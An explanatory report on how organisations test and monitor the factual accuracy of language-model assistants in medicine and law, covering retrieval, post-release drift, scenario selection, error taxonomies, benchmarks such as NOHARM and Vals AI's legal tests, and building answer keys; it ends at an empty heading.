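# Testing and monitoring the factual accuracy of language models in medicine, law and other high-stakes fields

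## What is tested before release and what can change afterwards

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer questions from doctors, lawyers, taxpayers and people claiming benefits. Medicine, law and public administration are high-stakes fields because someone who acts on a wrong answer can lose their health, their liberty or money they cannot replace. Organisations that offer such answers therefore test the models before release. They also need to keep checking afterwards, because a system that answered correctly when it was tested can be wrong a few months later.

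Factual accuracy is how well an answer's claims and omissions agree with the best current authority on the question. For a treatment question, that is usually the latest guideline from the responsible medical body. For a legal question, it is the statute in force and the most recent binding decision. Omissions count because an answer can name the right antibiotic and contain no false sentence, yet do serious harm by leaving out the allergy warning. Whether evaluators score omissions matters more than which category they put them in. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google staff, puts dangerous omissions under safety and keeps accuracy for other faults, such as fabricated claims or departures from medical consensus.

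The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in a product or service. Users interact with the system, which consists of the model, its instructions, its document search and its user interface. Even if the model does well when tested alone, the rest of the system remains untested.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model takes a piece of text and calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers train the model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its internal numbers so that it gives higher probabilities to the words that actually came next in a very large body of text. In post-training, they reward the kinds of answer they want. The model does not look anything up unless the system includes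 a search tool. It produces true and false sentences through the same calculation, and they are equally fluent.

Some falsehoods would follow even from flawless training text, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove under stated assumptions. Their argument turns the model into a classifier, which counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The rate at which the model produces false statements then obeys

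error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which the team argues is small after pretraining. For example, no pattern links a person's name to their birthday, so a model that never saw the date cannot tell it from the 364 wrong ones. The misclassification rate is therefore high and |V|/|E| is tiny, so the bound implies that the model will make errors. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A dose adjustment for a rare disease or one county's filing deadline is probably similar to a birthday, in that a model can't easily infer it from a pattern as it could a spelling rule.

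Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring rewards guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average. Guessing therefore gives a higher expected score than admitting ignorance whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising expressions of uncertainty.

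Models also make errors because their training text is out of date. The text ends at some date, and it includes older advice that was correct when written but has since been superseded. For *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 512 medical questions on which systematic reviews had changed the consensus. All eight models they tested relied on outdated knowledge.

### What retrieval adds

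A retrieval system turns the user's question into a search, takes the best-matching passages from an index of documents and adds them to the model's input so that the model answers from them. The advantage is that a deployer can replace a guideline in the index without waiting for a new model.

Whether retrieval improves accuracy depends largely on what the search finds. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts examine passages and answers for 200 questions. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none was. The experts judged 68% of GPT-4o's answers factual without retrieval and 62% with it. GPT-4o is now an old model. In a follow-up, the team improved the search queries and filtered out irrelevant passages, which beat conventional retrieval on average for all nine models tested.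 But the gain over using no retrieval was smaller for stronger models and disappeared for the two best.

Strong models still need documents where the advice is new. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, generated test cases from BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work, and measured how often seven of Google's Gemini models gave answers in line with it:

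| Test cases and material supplied | Average change against the model alone |
|---|---|
| 3,200 general cases, web search | +0.8 percentage points |
| 630 cases on recently revised advice, web search | +4.6 points |
| The same 630 cases, revised text supplied | +15.0 points |
| The same 630 cases, superseded text supplied | below the model alone, for every model |

A Gemini model also did the grading, though it matched physicians' four-level ratings in 178 of 200 cases. The last row of the table is the main concern for deployers, because an unmaintained index can be worse than no index.

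A model can be given the right document and still fail to apply it fully. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for each of 1,709 revisions. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the revision in 98.0% of cases and applied it in full in 77.9%. Overall, 91.6% of its answers were clinically acceptable, including many of the incomplete ones. A test that checks only whether the system found the new guideline would miss the incomplete answers that were not acceptable.

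### From exam questions to monitoring

Early tests of medical models used questions from doctors' exams. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US licensing exam, the best score was 60.2% in 2022, just above the pass mark. GPT-4 reached 86.1% in 2023. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports that two models had reached 94.7% by September 2026, against 87% for human experts. It also reports that mean accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the answer choices were removed from questions in MedQA and two similar sets. Part of that fall may come from the questions themselves, since a question written for four options can have several defensible answers without them. But the test without options is closer to clinical use, because clinicians do not give a model four answers to choose from.

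*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) reports that evaluation of new models has since shifted towards open-ended answers to realistic clinical scenarios. Physicians write a rubric, a list of separately scored points that a good answer must contain or avoid, and a second language model, called a judge model, uses it to grade the answers. HealthBench, which OpenAI names as one of its own tests in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, has 48,562 such points, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues see the field now moving on to continuous monitoring of models in use. They compare this to how hospitals keep reviewing the work of doctors who passed their exams long ago.

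### A hospital assistant, from test to release

Assistants for clinicians are already on the market. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* describes one that OpenAI offers free to verified physicians, pharmacists and some other professionals in the United States. The example used from here on is smaller and invented, including all its figures. A hospital group licenses a model from a developer. Its own staff write the instructions, fill the document index with guidelines and local protocols, and build the screen that clinicians type into. Clinicians ask the assistant 50,000 questions a month.

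Before release, the group tests the assistant on 400 scenarios, each a realistic question or case. Every scenario has an entry in the answer key, a dated record of what counts as a correct answer and on whose authority. The scenarios and the key together form the reference set. Staff grade the assistant's answers against the key, decide whether the results justify release, and let a limited number of clinicians try it first. With the invented numbers used here, if one answer in a hundred were wrong, clinicians would receive 500 wrong answers a month, which is more than the number of scenarios in the reference set.

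Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues divide such work into base model development, product development and monitoring after release. In the last phase, they make the product's developers responsible for tracking drift and the organisation that adopts it responsible for clinical safety. The hypothetical hospital group assembled its own product, so it is responsible for most of both tasks.

| Stage | Who does the work | Data they can see |
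|---|---|---|
| Testing the base model | Developer | Training data, internal versions and its own test results, but not the hospital's scenarios |
| Testing the assembled system | Hospital group | Scenarios, answer key and every test answer, but not the training data |
| Trial with clinicians | Hospital group | Questions, answers and what the clinicians did next |
| Monitoring after release | Hospital group, with the developer watching its own service | The hospital sees live questions, answers and patient records; the developer sees what the contract and privacy law allow |

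In the bottom row's example, the developer knows when it changed the model but cannot tell whether the answers about sepsis got worse, while the hospital can check the answers but may never learn that the model changed. This split in information is common well beyond hospitals, and practitioners complained about it in the workshops behind *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST.

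### What can change after release

Drift is a change over time in how often a deployed system's answers are correct, whatever the cause. A short formula separates the causes. Write accuracy at time t as

A(t) = the probability that f(x) agrees with a(x), for a question x drawn from Q

where f is the system, a is the authority in force and Q is the mix of questions that users ask. Each of these can change while the others stay put. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review of how medical AI degrades, use the statistical names: a change in the inputs is covariate shift, and a change in the correct output for the same input, for instance after a guideline update, is concept shift.

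A reference set that nobody updates holds a and Q fixed, so rerunning it after a change and comparing the results item by item (a regression test) can reveal only changes in f. The test can also mislead when a guideline has changed but the answer key has not, because it then marks an up-to-date answer wrong and an outdated one right. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on both a persistent set and a fresh one that reflects changed conditions.

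The system can change after release if a developer releases a new model version or a deployer edits the instructions or re-indexes the documents. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a model update at the University of California, San Francisco, that altered the notes an AI scribe drafted for the rheumatology department. The drafts became more concise and were structured differently, and clinicians then made fewer edits to cut or rearrange them. A separate check would be needed to tell whether the notes also became more accurate. The department knew about this update, but vendors often don't announce theirs, so Nananukul and Kejriwal logged the exact model identifier and time of every request. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time when asked the same radiology exam questions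 several months apart. Some of that may be ordinary randomness, since a model can answer the same question differently on the same day.

A model's correct answer can become wrong after release, without any change to the model, when the guideline or law behind it changes. In 2024 the European Association of Urology's guideline recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer. The 2025 edition removed the recommendation after the drug's US approval for that cancer was withdrawn, so an assistant that repeated its 2024 answer was now wrong. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this case to illustrate stale knowledge. A court ruling can also make an answer wrong overnight. An answer that treated *Roe v. Wade* as binding US law was correct until June 2022, when the Supreme Court overruled it.

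The way people use a tool can change after release. New users bring new questions, sometimes in other languages or from other health systems, and existing users change how they ask as they get used to the tool. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 731 pairs of scenarios on topics where US and international advice differ, and graded each version against its own regional guidance. Without search or documents, the models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the US versions. Some answers to international cases used local terms, such as a 999 ambulance transfer, but applied US thresholds for diagnosis or treatment. Supplying the matching regional text cut the gap to 5.4 points. If the invented hospital group tested its assistant on US cases and then opened it to a partner clinic in Britain, the assistant could be less accurate there from the first day, and rerunning the original 400 scenarios would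 not show the difference.

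## Choosing the test scenarios and defining an error

### From intended use to scenarios

A test score holds only for the kinds of question in the test. The hospital group therefore has to settle what its assistant is for before it collects any scenarios, and it does this in a statement of intended use. The statement should name the users, the subjects, the places and languages, the documents behind the answers, and what users will do with an answer. It should also list what is out of scope. The invented group's version might read:

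> The assistant answers questions in English from the group's doctors, nurses and pharmacists about the diagnosis and drug treatment of adults at its US sites. It answers from the guidelines and local protocols in its index. Clinicians check the answer before acting on it. The assistant does not advise on children or chemotherapy doses.

The group can derive scenarios from each phrase. Nurses and pharmacists will use the assistant, so the scenarios should include their questions as well as doctors'. The assistant answers from local protocols, so some scenarios should cover points where a protocol differs from the national guideline. The exclusions need scenarios too. Someone will eventually ask about a child, and the assistant should then decline and name a service that can help.

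One possible split of the 400 scenarios, again with invented numbers:

| Kind of scenario | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, in proportion to how often each subject comes up | 200 |
| Subjects where a wrong answer could cause serious harm, such as reversing an anticoagulant | 100 |
| Advice that changed in the past year | 40 |
| Questions with a decisive fact missing | 30 |
| Out-of-scope questions and false premises | 30 |

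Half of the scenarios in this set are harder than ordinary use, so the raw score will probably understate accuracy in use. Suppose the assistant gets 95% of the ordinary scenarios right and 80% of the harder ones, for a raw score of 87.5%. If the harder kinds make up 5% of live questions, expected accuracy in use is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 80%, or about 94%. The group should still report the two rates separately, because if accuracy on the harder questions fell from 80% to 60%, the weighted figure would drop by only one point.

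Results can also differ by type of user. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* has 262 expert-written questions on US immigration law, covering seven kinds of user, such as employers and university advisers. As of 28 October 2026, the best model earned an average of 75.4% of the points in the experts' rubrics. For the most vulnerable users, who include people with temporary protection from deportation, the highest score was 63.9%.

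### Where the scenarios come from

Real past questions are the best guide to what people ask. Before launch nobody has asked the assistant anything, but the hospital group probably has messages from general physicians to specialists and calls to a pharmacy advice line. To build the benchmark in *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) started with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care physician writes to a specialist for advice. Three physicians sampled these for cases with enough detail and clinical significance, and picked 149 candidates. The final set has 100 cases, each included only if every specialist reviewing it approved both the case and the recommendations. That makes scoring fairer but removes questions on which good doctors disagree, which may be the ones clinicians most want help with. The physicians altered details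 to protect patients' identities, so the cases are edited reconstructions.

Experts can write scenarios for situations with few past records, but their cases tend to be tidy. In *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) wrote one short case for each of 59 recommendations in four European guidelines on colorectal endoscopy. Every case therefore had an answer in a guideline, which is often not true of clinicians' questions.

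A language model can write thousands of cases cheaply, and Bergamaschi and colleagues used one to do this from a clinical reference work. Such cases mostly cover what the source text states plainly, and a model may leave out the same complications that it fails to account for when answering a case. Wu and colleagues used models for the narrower job of writing changes to cases, such as an extra item of medical history. Specialists received 20 of these changes for each case and chose ten that altered the presentation but not the right advice.

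Testers can also try to provoke errors. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked a Thomson Reuters legal tool a question that wrongly assumed Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage. The tool did not correct the mistake and added more false information. Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, used a leading question in which a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether treatment may stop. The correct answer is no, because the standard course lasts six months. Another method is to leave out a necessary fact. Sehwag (2026), in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*, describes 1,860 scenarios under Singapore law that test, among other things, whether models recognise the resulting ambiguity.

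| Source | Over-represents | Under-represents |
|---|---|---|
| Real past questions | Common problems, past practice, questions people already knew to ask | Rare emergencies, new advice, new groups of users |
| Expert-written cases | Textbook presentations with an agreed answer | Missing facts, irrelevant detail, careless wording |
| Model-generated cases | Whatever the source document states plainly | Local practice, questions that no document covers |
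| Attempts to provoke errors | Weaknesses the testers already suspect | Ordinary use |

The error rate on cases designed to provoke errors is not an estimate of the error rate in use, and averaging these cases with the others makes the result hard to interpret. The hospital group should record where each scenario came from and report results separately for each source.

### Naming errors and grading their severity

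Reviewers need to agree on names for errors before they read any answers. The two citation examples below concern China's Civil Code and come from *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal AI agents.

| Kind of error | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Restarting a cancer drug after a severe reaction to it | Wu and colleagues |
| Omission | Failing to refer a child with malaria who cannot drink for urgent care | Oladimeji and colleagues |
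| Invented citation | Citing Article 1300 of a code that has 1,260 articles | *LexAgentHallu* |
| Misapplied citation | Citing Article 1062 on joint marital debts, when it governs joint marital property | *LexAgentHallu* |
| Outdated advice | Applying the "undue burden" test to US abortion law after the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022 | Magesh and colleagues |
| Overstated certainty | Writing "must" where the guideline makes a weak recommendation | Maida and colleagues |

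These categories overlap. Outdated advice is usually also a commission, and an answer can omit a new warning because its source is old. Two reviewers can therefore agree about what went wrong and still classify it differently. A simpler approach that avoids this is to record whether each error is a commission or an omission, which of the more specific labels applies, and how severe it is.

To grade severity, Wu and colleagues had physicians rate every action a doctor might take in a case from 1 to 9. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 mean that omitting the action could cause mild, moderate and severe harm respectively. Ratings of 3, 2 and 1 mean that taking it could cause mild, moderate and severe harm respectively. Ratings from 4 to 6 mean the balance is uncertain, and neither taking nor omitting the action counts as an error. The benchmark's overall score gives mild, moderate and severe harms weights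 of 1, 8 and 24. The team chose these weights because the ranking of models was stable at nearby values. The weights are not an estimate of how much worse a severe harm is than a mild one, and a hospital that wants a figure for that has to choose its own.

Legal errors need a different scale, since the harm is usually a lost right or a missed date. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, suggest asking whether the user would plausibly act differently about a deadline, remedy, duty or choice of court if a statement's truth changed. If so, the statement needs legal authority behind it. On high-risk questions, they would give a system no credit for its choice of response if it states an unsupported deadline, or an unsupported custody or immigration consequence, as settled law.

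An ordinary accuracy check is likely to miss overstated certainty when the advice itself is right. Maida and colleagues put their 59 cases to GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and asked for the most appropriate management under current guidelines. Three experts judged the content of the answers and, separately, whether the wording matched the strength of the recommendation and the quality of its evidence. The content agreed with the guideline in 54 cases (91.5%), but the wording was suitable in only 44 (74.6%). The gap came mainly from the 15 weak recommendations. GPT-5.2 followed the guideline on 14 of them but worded only five with suitable caution. Using "should" for a weak recommendation removes the room that the guideline panel left for the patient's preferences and the doctor's judgement.

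When the team told the model to consider the strength of the recommendation and adjust its wording, suitable answers rose to 56 of 59. This fix is easy and worth putting in the assistant's standing instructions, since few clinicians will type it themselves. But the new prompt more or less described the marking scheme, and the team collected only one answer per case. The reviewers also knew how strong each recommendation was, because they needed that information to judge the wording.

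### NOHARM and potentially harmful advice

NOHARM, the benchmark Wu and colleagues built, is the most detailed attempt so far to count harmful omissions alongside harmful recommendations. Its 1,100 items consist of the 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and ten variants of each case. To build the rubrics, the team asked eight language models to suggest both good and bad actions for every case. The models made 17,278 suggestions, and a physician merged these into 4,249 distinct actions with help from models. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action, giving 12,747 ratings. An action counted as severe only if all three rated it severe.

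In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. Her next dose is due in two weeks, and her doctor asks whether she can continue, as she wants to. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Its answer was graded as having no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with preventive drugs and a slower infusion. That plan could seem careful to a doctor because it includes monitoring and a warning about another reaction.

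The main comparison covered 20 recent models and four clinical products that use retrieval. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had at least one potentially severe error. The four clinical products had the lowest rates, with no statistically significant differences among them. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a test that looked only for false or dangerous statements would have missed most of the errors the physicians considered severe.

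For comparison, the team scored an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing. It had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model, so silence is not the safe option. But outperforming this adviser is a low bar. It makes every possible omission and no commissions, so 37% is the share of cases in which a severe omission was possible. The figure of 24.6% looks much worse against 37% than against 100%, even allowing for the minority of severe errors that were commissions.

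Every model did worse on the variants, in which details changed but the right advice did not. The clinical products lost less than the general models. Some of this decline probably comes from how it was measured. The team plotted the worst score among each case's variants, and the worst of ten attempts is usually lower than the worst of two, even if the model is merely inconsistent. Either way, one good answer to one wording is weak evidence that another clinician who describes the same patient differently will also get good advice. The variants are not equivalent to 1,000 extra independent cases, because results on versions of the same case tend to be correlated.

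Wu and colleagues published 30% of the cases and kept 70% private, so that developers could inspect the method without training on the whole test. Models' scores on the two parts were closely correlated (r = 0.95). To see what cheating would look like, the team gave one model the published answers in its prompt and trained another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, and no system in the main comparison showed that pattern. The hospital group could do the same on a small scale by hiding some of its 400 scenarios from the staff who write the assistant's instructions, because adjusting a prompt until it passes a known set of questions also fits it to the test.

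"Potential for harm" means that harm could follow if someone carried out the advice as written and did nothing else. It does not measure how often patients are harmed, because physicians can reject bad advice or add a missing step. The team's separate randomised study examines what physicians do when given an AI's answer. The automatic grader was also strict, and often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist replying to a colleague might reasonably leave to that colleague.

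The cases also limit the result. They were puzzling but mostly non-urgent outpatient problems from one academic medical centre, and the raters mainly worked in academic centres too. The share of the hospital assistant's 50,000 monthly answers that contain a potentially severe error could therefore differ from the 2.9% measured on NOHARM. The assistant might do better on routine dosing questions and worse on emergencies.

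### Independent tests of legal research tools

The legal publisher LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations in its first AI tools, and Thomson Reuters said that its tools avoided hallucinations by relying on the company's own vetted content. Magesh and colleagues tested those claims in 2024 with more than 200 questions, and registered their plan in advance so that they could not adjust it to the results. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The two companies' tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions.

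| Tool, 2024 | Result |
|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | Accurate on 65% of questions, the best of those tested |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Accurate on 42%, with nearly twice as many hallucinations as the other legal tools |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Incomplete answers on more than 60% |

All three legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database. These figures are now out of date because both the models and the products have changed. The definition of an error remains more useful, because a tool can misstate what cases decided even when its company truthfully promises that every link leads to a real case.

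Newer tests give higher scores but cover different products. For Vals AI's *VLAIR*, law firms supplied 200 research questions typical of everyday practice, with reference answers. In July 2025 Vals AI put the questions to three legal products, ChatGPT, and lawyers who could use any tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the sources cited for 40% and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, the same as the legal products' average, but the legal products did better on sources. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

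The lawyers' score may be too low because they wrote shorter answers and lost points for omitting details in the reference answers. Participation was voluntary, and companies could withdraw before publication. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part and that vLex withdrew. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis were the two companies in the 2024 test, so this one can't show whether their tools improved. A deployer choosing between products would have to test them with its own questions.

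Vals AI's tests from autumn 2026 cover newer models and questions that people without a lawyer might ask. On *Immigration Bench*, the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, met every point in the rubric on only 26.3% of questions, although its average was 75.4%. Across 25 models, answers met 64.0% of the rubric points on established law but only 7.3% of those on rules from 2025 and 2026. With web search, the best model reached 43.1% on the recent rules. People who use an immigration adviser are likely to ask about recent rules because those changes have just disrupted their plans.

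A second test used 504 scenarios, half of them kept private, about ordinary civil problems in six US states. According to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*, 23 models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining legal concepts, but only 30% to 50% when they had to identify a particular service, such as a local legal-aid office. No model reached the 80% overall that Vals AI had set as its threshold for a dependable first contact, but the models would have looked ready if the scenarios had asked only for explanations of the law.

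### When the citation is real but does not support the claim

Invented cases get most of the attention. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a public database of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide that involve material fabricated by AI, over 800 of them involving licensed lawyers. But invented cases are the easier error to catch, because a program can compare each citation with an index of real ones and flag those it can't find. Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers such a service, with more than 18 million citations.

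A misapplied citation passes that check. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An assistant says yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). The rule exists and does set a 30-day limit for appeals, but the next paragraph, 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. This error would only make the user hurry. If the assistant gave the 60-day rule to someone who had sued a private company, that person could lose the right to appeal.

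To catch the error, a reviewer has to read the rule, notice the exception and connect it with a fact in the question. Taranukhin and Shwartz write the relation to be checked as W(c, a, k), where c is the claim, a is the authority cited for it and k is the legal context, including the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. A lookup tests only whether a exists. Comparing the sentence with its source can also miss the error, because "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) says 30 days" is true. The error appears only when the reviewer also considers k. Other failures of this kind include citing a dissenting opinion as if it were the court's ruling and relying on a case that a higher court has since overturned. Hicks notes that commercial citators, databases that track how later courts treated a case, can help with overturned cases. She recommends a careful read to catch a case that never supported the point.

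Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their scheme on six deliberately tricky questions. They wrote 18 answers by hand and labelled 42 pairs of claim and authority. This shows that reviewers can apply the labels, but not how common the error is, because no real system wrote the answers. Retrieval probably makes this error a larger share of those that remain, because a system that cites from a database of real cases is less likely to invent one.

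The same thing can happen in medicine when an assistant cites a real guideline that excludes the patient. The hospital group's reviewers should therefore read the cited passage and check that it applies to the patient in the scenario, which takes far longer than checking that the link works.

### Other languages and other versions of the system

A model's scores in English can be a very poor guide to its accuracy in another language. Oladimeji and colleagues wrote 12 questions on malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, each in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. They gave the questions to five small models that run on ordinary local hardware and to one frontier model, reached through Google's Gemini service. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian national guidelines, from 2 for correct to −1 for actively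 harmful.

| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five local models, average score | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| Frontier model, average score | 2.00 | 1.75 |

One of the five local models timed out on most Hausa prompts, another sometimes replied in Swahili, and others gave fluent but wrong advice, which is more dangerous because a reader may follow it. Two of the five had extra medical training, but it did not help them in Hausa. In the first count, 38% of the local models' Hausa answers were harmful, compared with 5% of their English answers. The Hausa figure fell to 25% after the team decided whether an unintelligible reply to an emergency counts as harm.

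The drop for local models is too large to dismiss, even with so few questions. The evidence that frontier models are safe in Hausa is much weaker. The team lost some of the frontier model's answers to service errors, and the published averages are exactly what would result if it had answered only the four tuberculosis questions in each language. On those four, the local models would average about 0.05 in Hausa, so the gap is still wide, but the frontier model's 1.75 would be an average of only four answers.

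The local models were also quantised, meaning their internal numbers had been rounded to save memory. Developers and deployers compress models this way to run them on cheaper machines. The Hausa study can't show how much the compression harmed performance, because the local models were also far smaller than the frontier one. To measure that, a tester would have to run the same model with and without compression on the same questions. The study does show that a frontier model's score is no evidence about the small, compressed model that a clinic with poor internet access can run.

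Even with the model unchanged, the rest of the system affects how often it makes dangerous errors. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. Radiologists had marked in advance which wrong options could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. The team called choosing one of these a high-risk error, and used "dangerous overconfidence" for harmful wrong answers that a model gave consistently when asked repeatedly. Averages for five of the conditions were:

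| Material supplied with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Explanation written by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same, plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Passages from a standard search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |

The clinicians knew the correct answer when they wrote the explanations, so the second row is an upper limit that deployed systems should not be expected to reach. The last two rows matter more to a deployer. The multi-step search was more accurate than the standard one, but it made slightly more high-risk errors and was dangerously overconfident clearly more often, so choosing between them on accuracy alone would favor the riskier search.

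Harmful errors also clustered on certain questions. When the models were given no material, more than half of them made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions. The hospital group should look for scenarios like these in its own results and keep them in the reference set, even if they make the average look worse. If the developer offers a cheaper compressed model, or staff want to replace the search tool, the group should run a regression test and compare severe errors as well as the total score.

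## Building the answer key

The hospital group can't use its 400 scenarios until someone has decided what a correct answer to each one contains. If an entry in the answer key is wrong, the test marks good answers wrong and bad ones right, and nobody can detect the error from the total score. Building the key takes six steps: choose an authority for each scenario, write the points that a good answer must contain or avoid, have experts rate those points independently, settle the disagreements, record the source and date of every entry, and hold some scenarios back from publication.

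### Choosing the authority

| Authority | Works well for | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline or statute | Common questions with settled advice | No guideline covers the case, or the evidence behind it is weak |
| Expert panel | Patients with several diseases, gaps between guidelines | Experts legitimately differ, or share a habit that the evidence doesn't support |
| Source document, such as a patient's record | Questions about what the document contains | The document is wrong, or someone misreads it |
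| Later outcome, such as a biopsy or an appeal ruling | Diagnoses and predictions | The outcome depended on luck, or on facts that nobody had at the time |

Anyone can look up a guideline or statute, and it carries a date, but it has to come from the place where the model will be used. The 2,500 cases in *ClinConsensus* follow Chinese clinical practice, so a model graded with its rubrics would probably lose points for some advice that is correct in Boston.

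Guideline panels write for typical patients. Someone with kidney failure, an irregular heartbeat and a recent bleed may fall under several conflicting guidelines, and then only experts can supply an answer. If a guideline covers the case but makes only a weak recommendation, the entry should note that the recommendation is weak and count a reasonable alternative as correct. Otherwise the test would penalise the caution that Maida and colleagues found lacking in GPT-5.2.

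Later outcomes are a poor guide to whether advice was good, even though they seem the most objective authority. If a patient with chest pain goes home untested and turns out to be fine, that does not show that skipping the tests was right. Similarly, if an appeal court later settles a question that was open when a client asked it, "the courts haven't decided this" was still the correct answer at the time.

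When good experts disagree, the group can drop the scenario (as NOHARM did), accept more than one answer, or require the assistant to explain that practice varies. Requiring the explanation is probably best for an assistant that clinicians consult about hard decisions, because the clinician needs to know that the decision is a matter of judgement.

### Writing the expected points

Each point should be specific enough for a grader to check without already knowing the answer, such as "limits paracetamol to 4 g in 24 hours" rather than "gives safe dosing advice".

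In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much rubrics miss. They took answers to questions from three medical benchmarks, had a model insert a single clinical error into each, and scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. On all three benchmarks, the most common result was no change in score. One altered answer contained a hundredfold overdose. On HealthBench, scores distinguished the original answers from the altered ones only slightly better than chance (0.599, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On HealthBench Professional the result was close to chance, probably in part because its rubrics average 2.16 points per question, compared with 11.45 for HealthBench.

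Some of the inserted errors were minor, but clinical reviewers judged that about 80% of a sample would change the diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the rubrics missed most often, even though reviewers agreed that these errors mattered. The hospital group can reduce this risk by writing the correct numbers into its rubrics, but it cannot list every possible error in advance. When Farrow and colleagues added a point for each type of error, graders caught 90.6% of the invented evidence but also flagged many real studies as invented, especially recent ones.

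The group also has to decide how much each point is worth. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that summarise clinical evidence, uses

score = max(0, points earned − penalties) ÷ all the positive points available

An answer loses 6 points for an invented citation and earns 5 for getting both the direction and the size of a treatment's effect right, so an answer with a correct conclusion and one fake source can score zero. One author drafted these weights, and physicians are still reviewing them. The benchmark also includes an easy check that any deployer could copy, in which a judge model receives an empty answer and must find that it meets none of the points. This would expose a badly written point such as "does not recommend surgery", which an empty answer would meet.

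A language model can write the first draft of the answer key. For *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, a model drafted each rubric from the original doctor's reply, and physicians sent it back for revision until they had no more changes. They removed points that only repeated the original doctor's wording or habits. A reviewer who starts from a plausible draft may not notice what is missing, so the hospital group could have one expert list the essential points before opening the draft.

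### Independent ratings and the RAND/UCLA method

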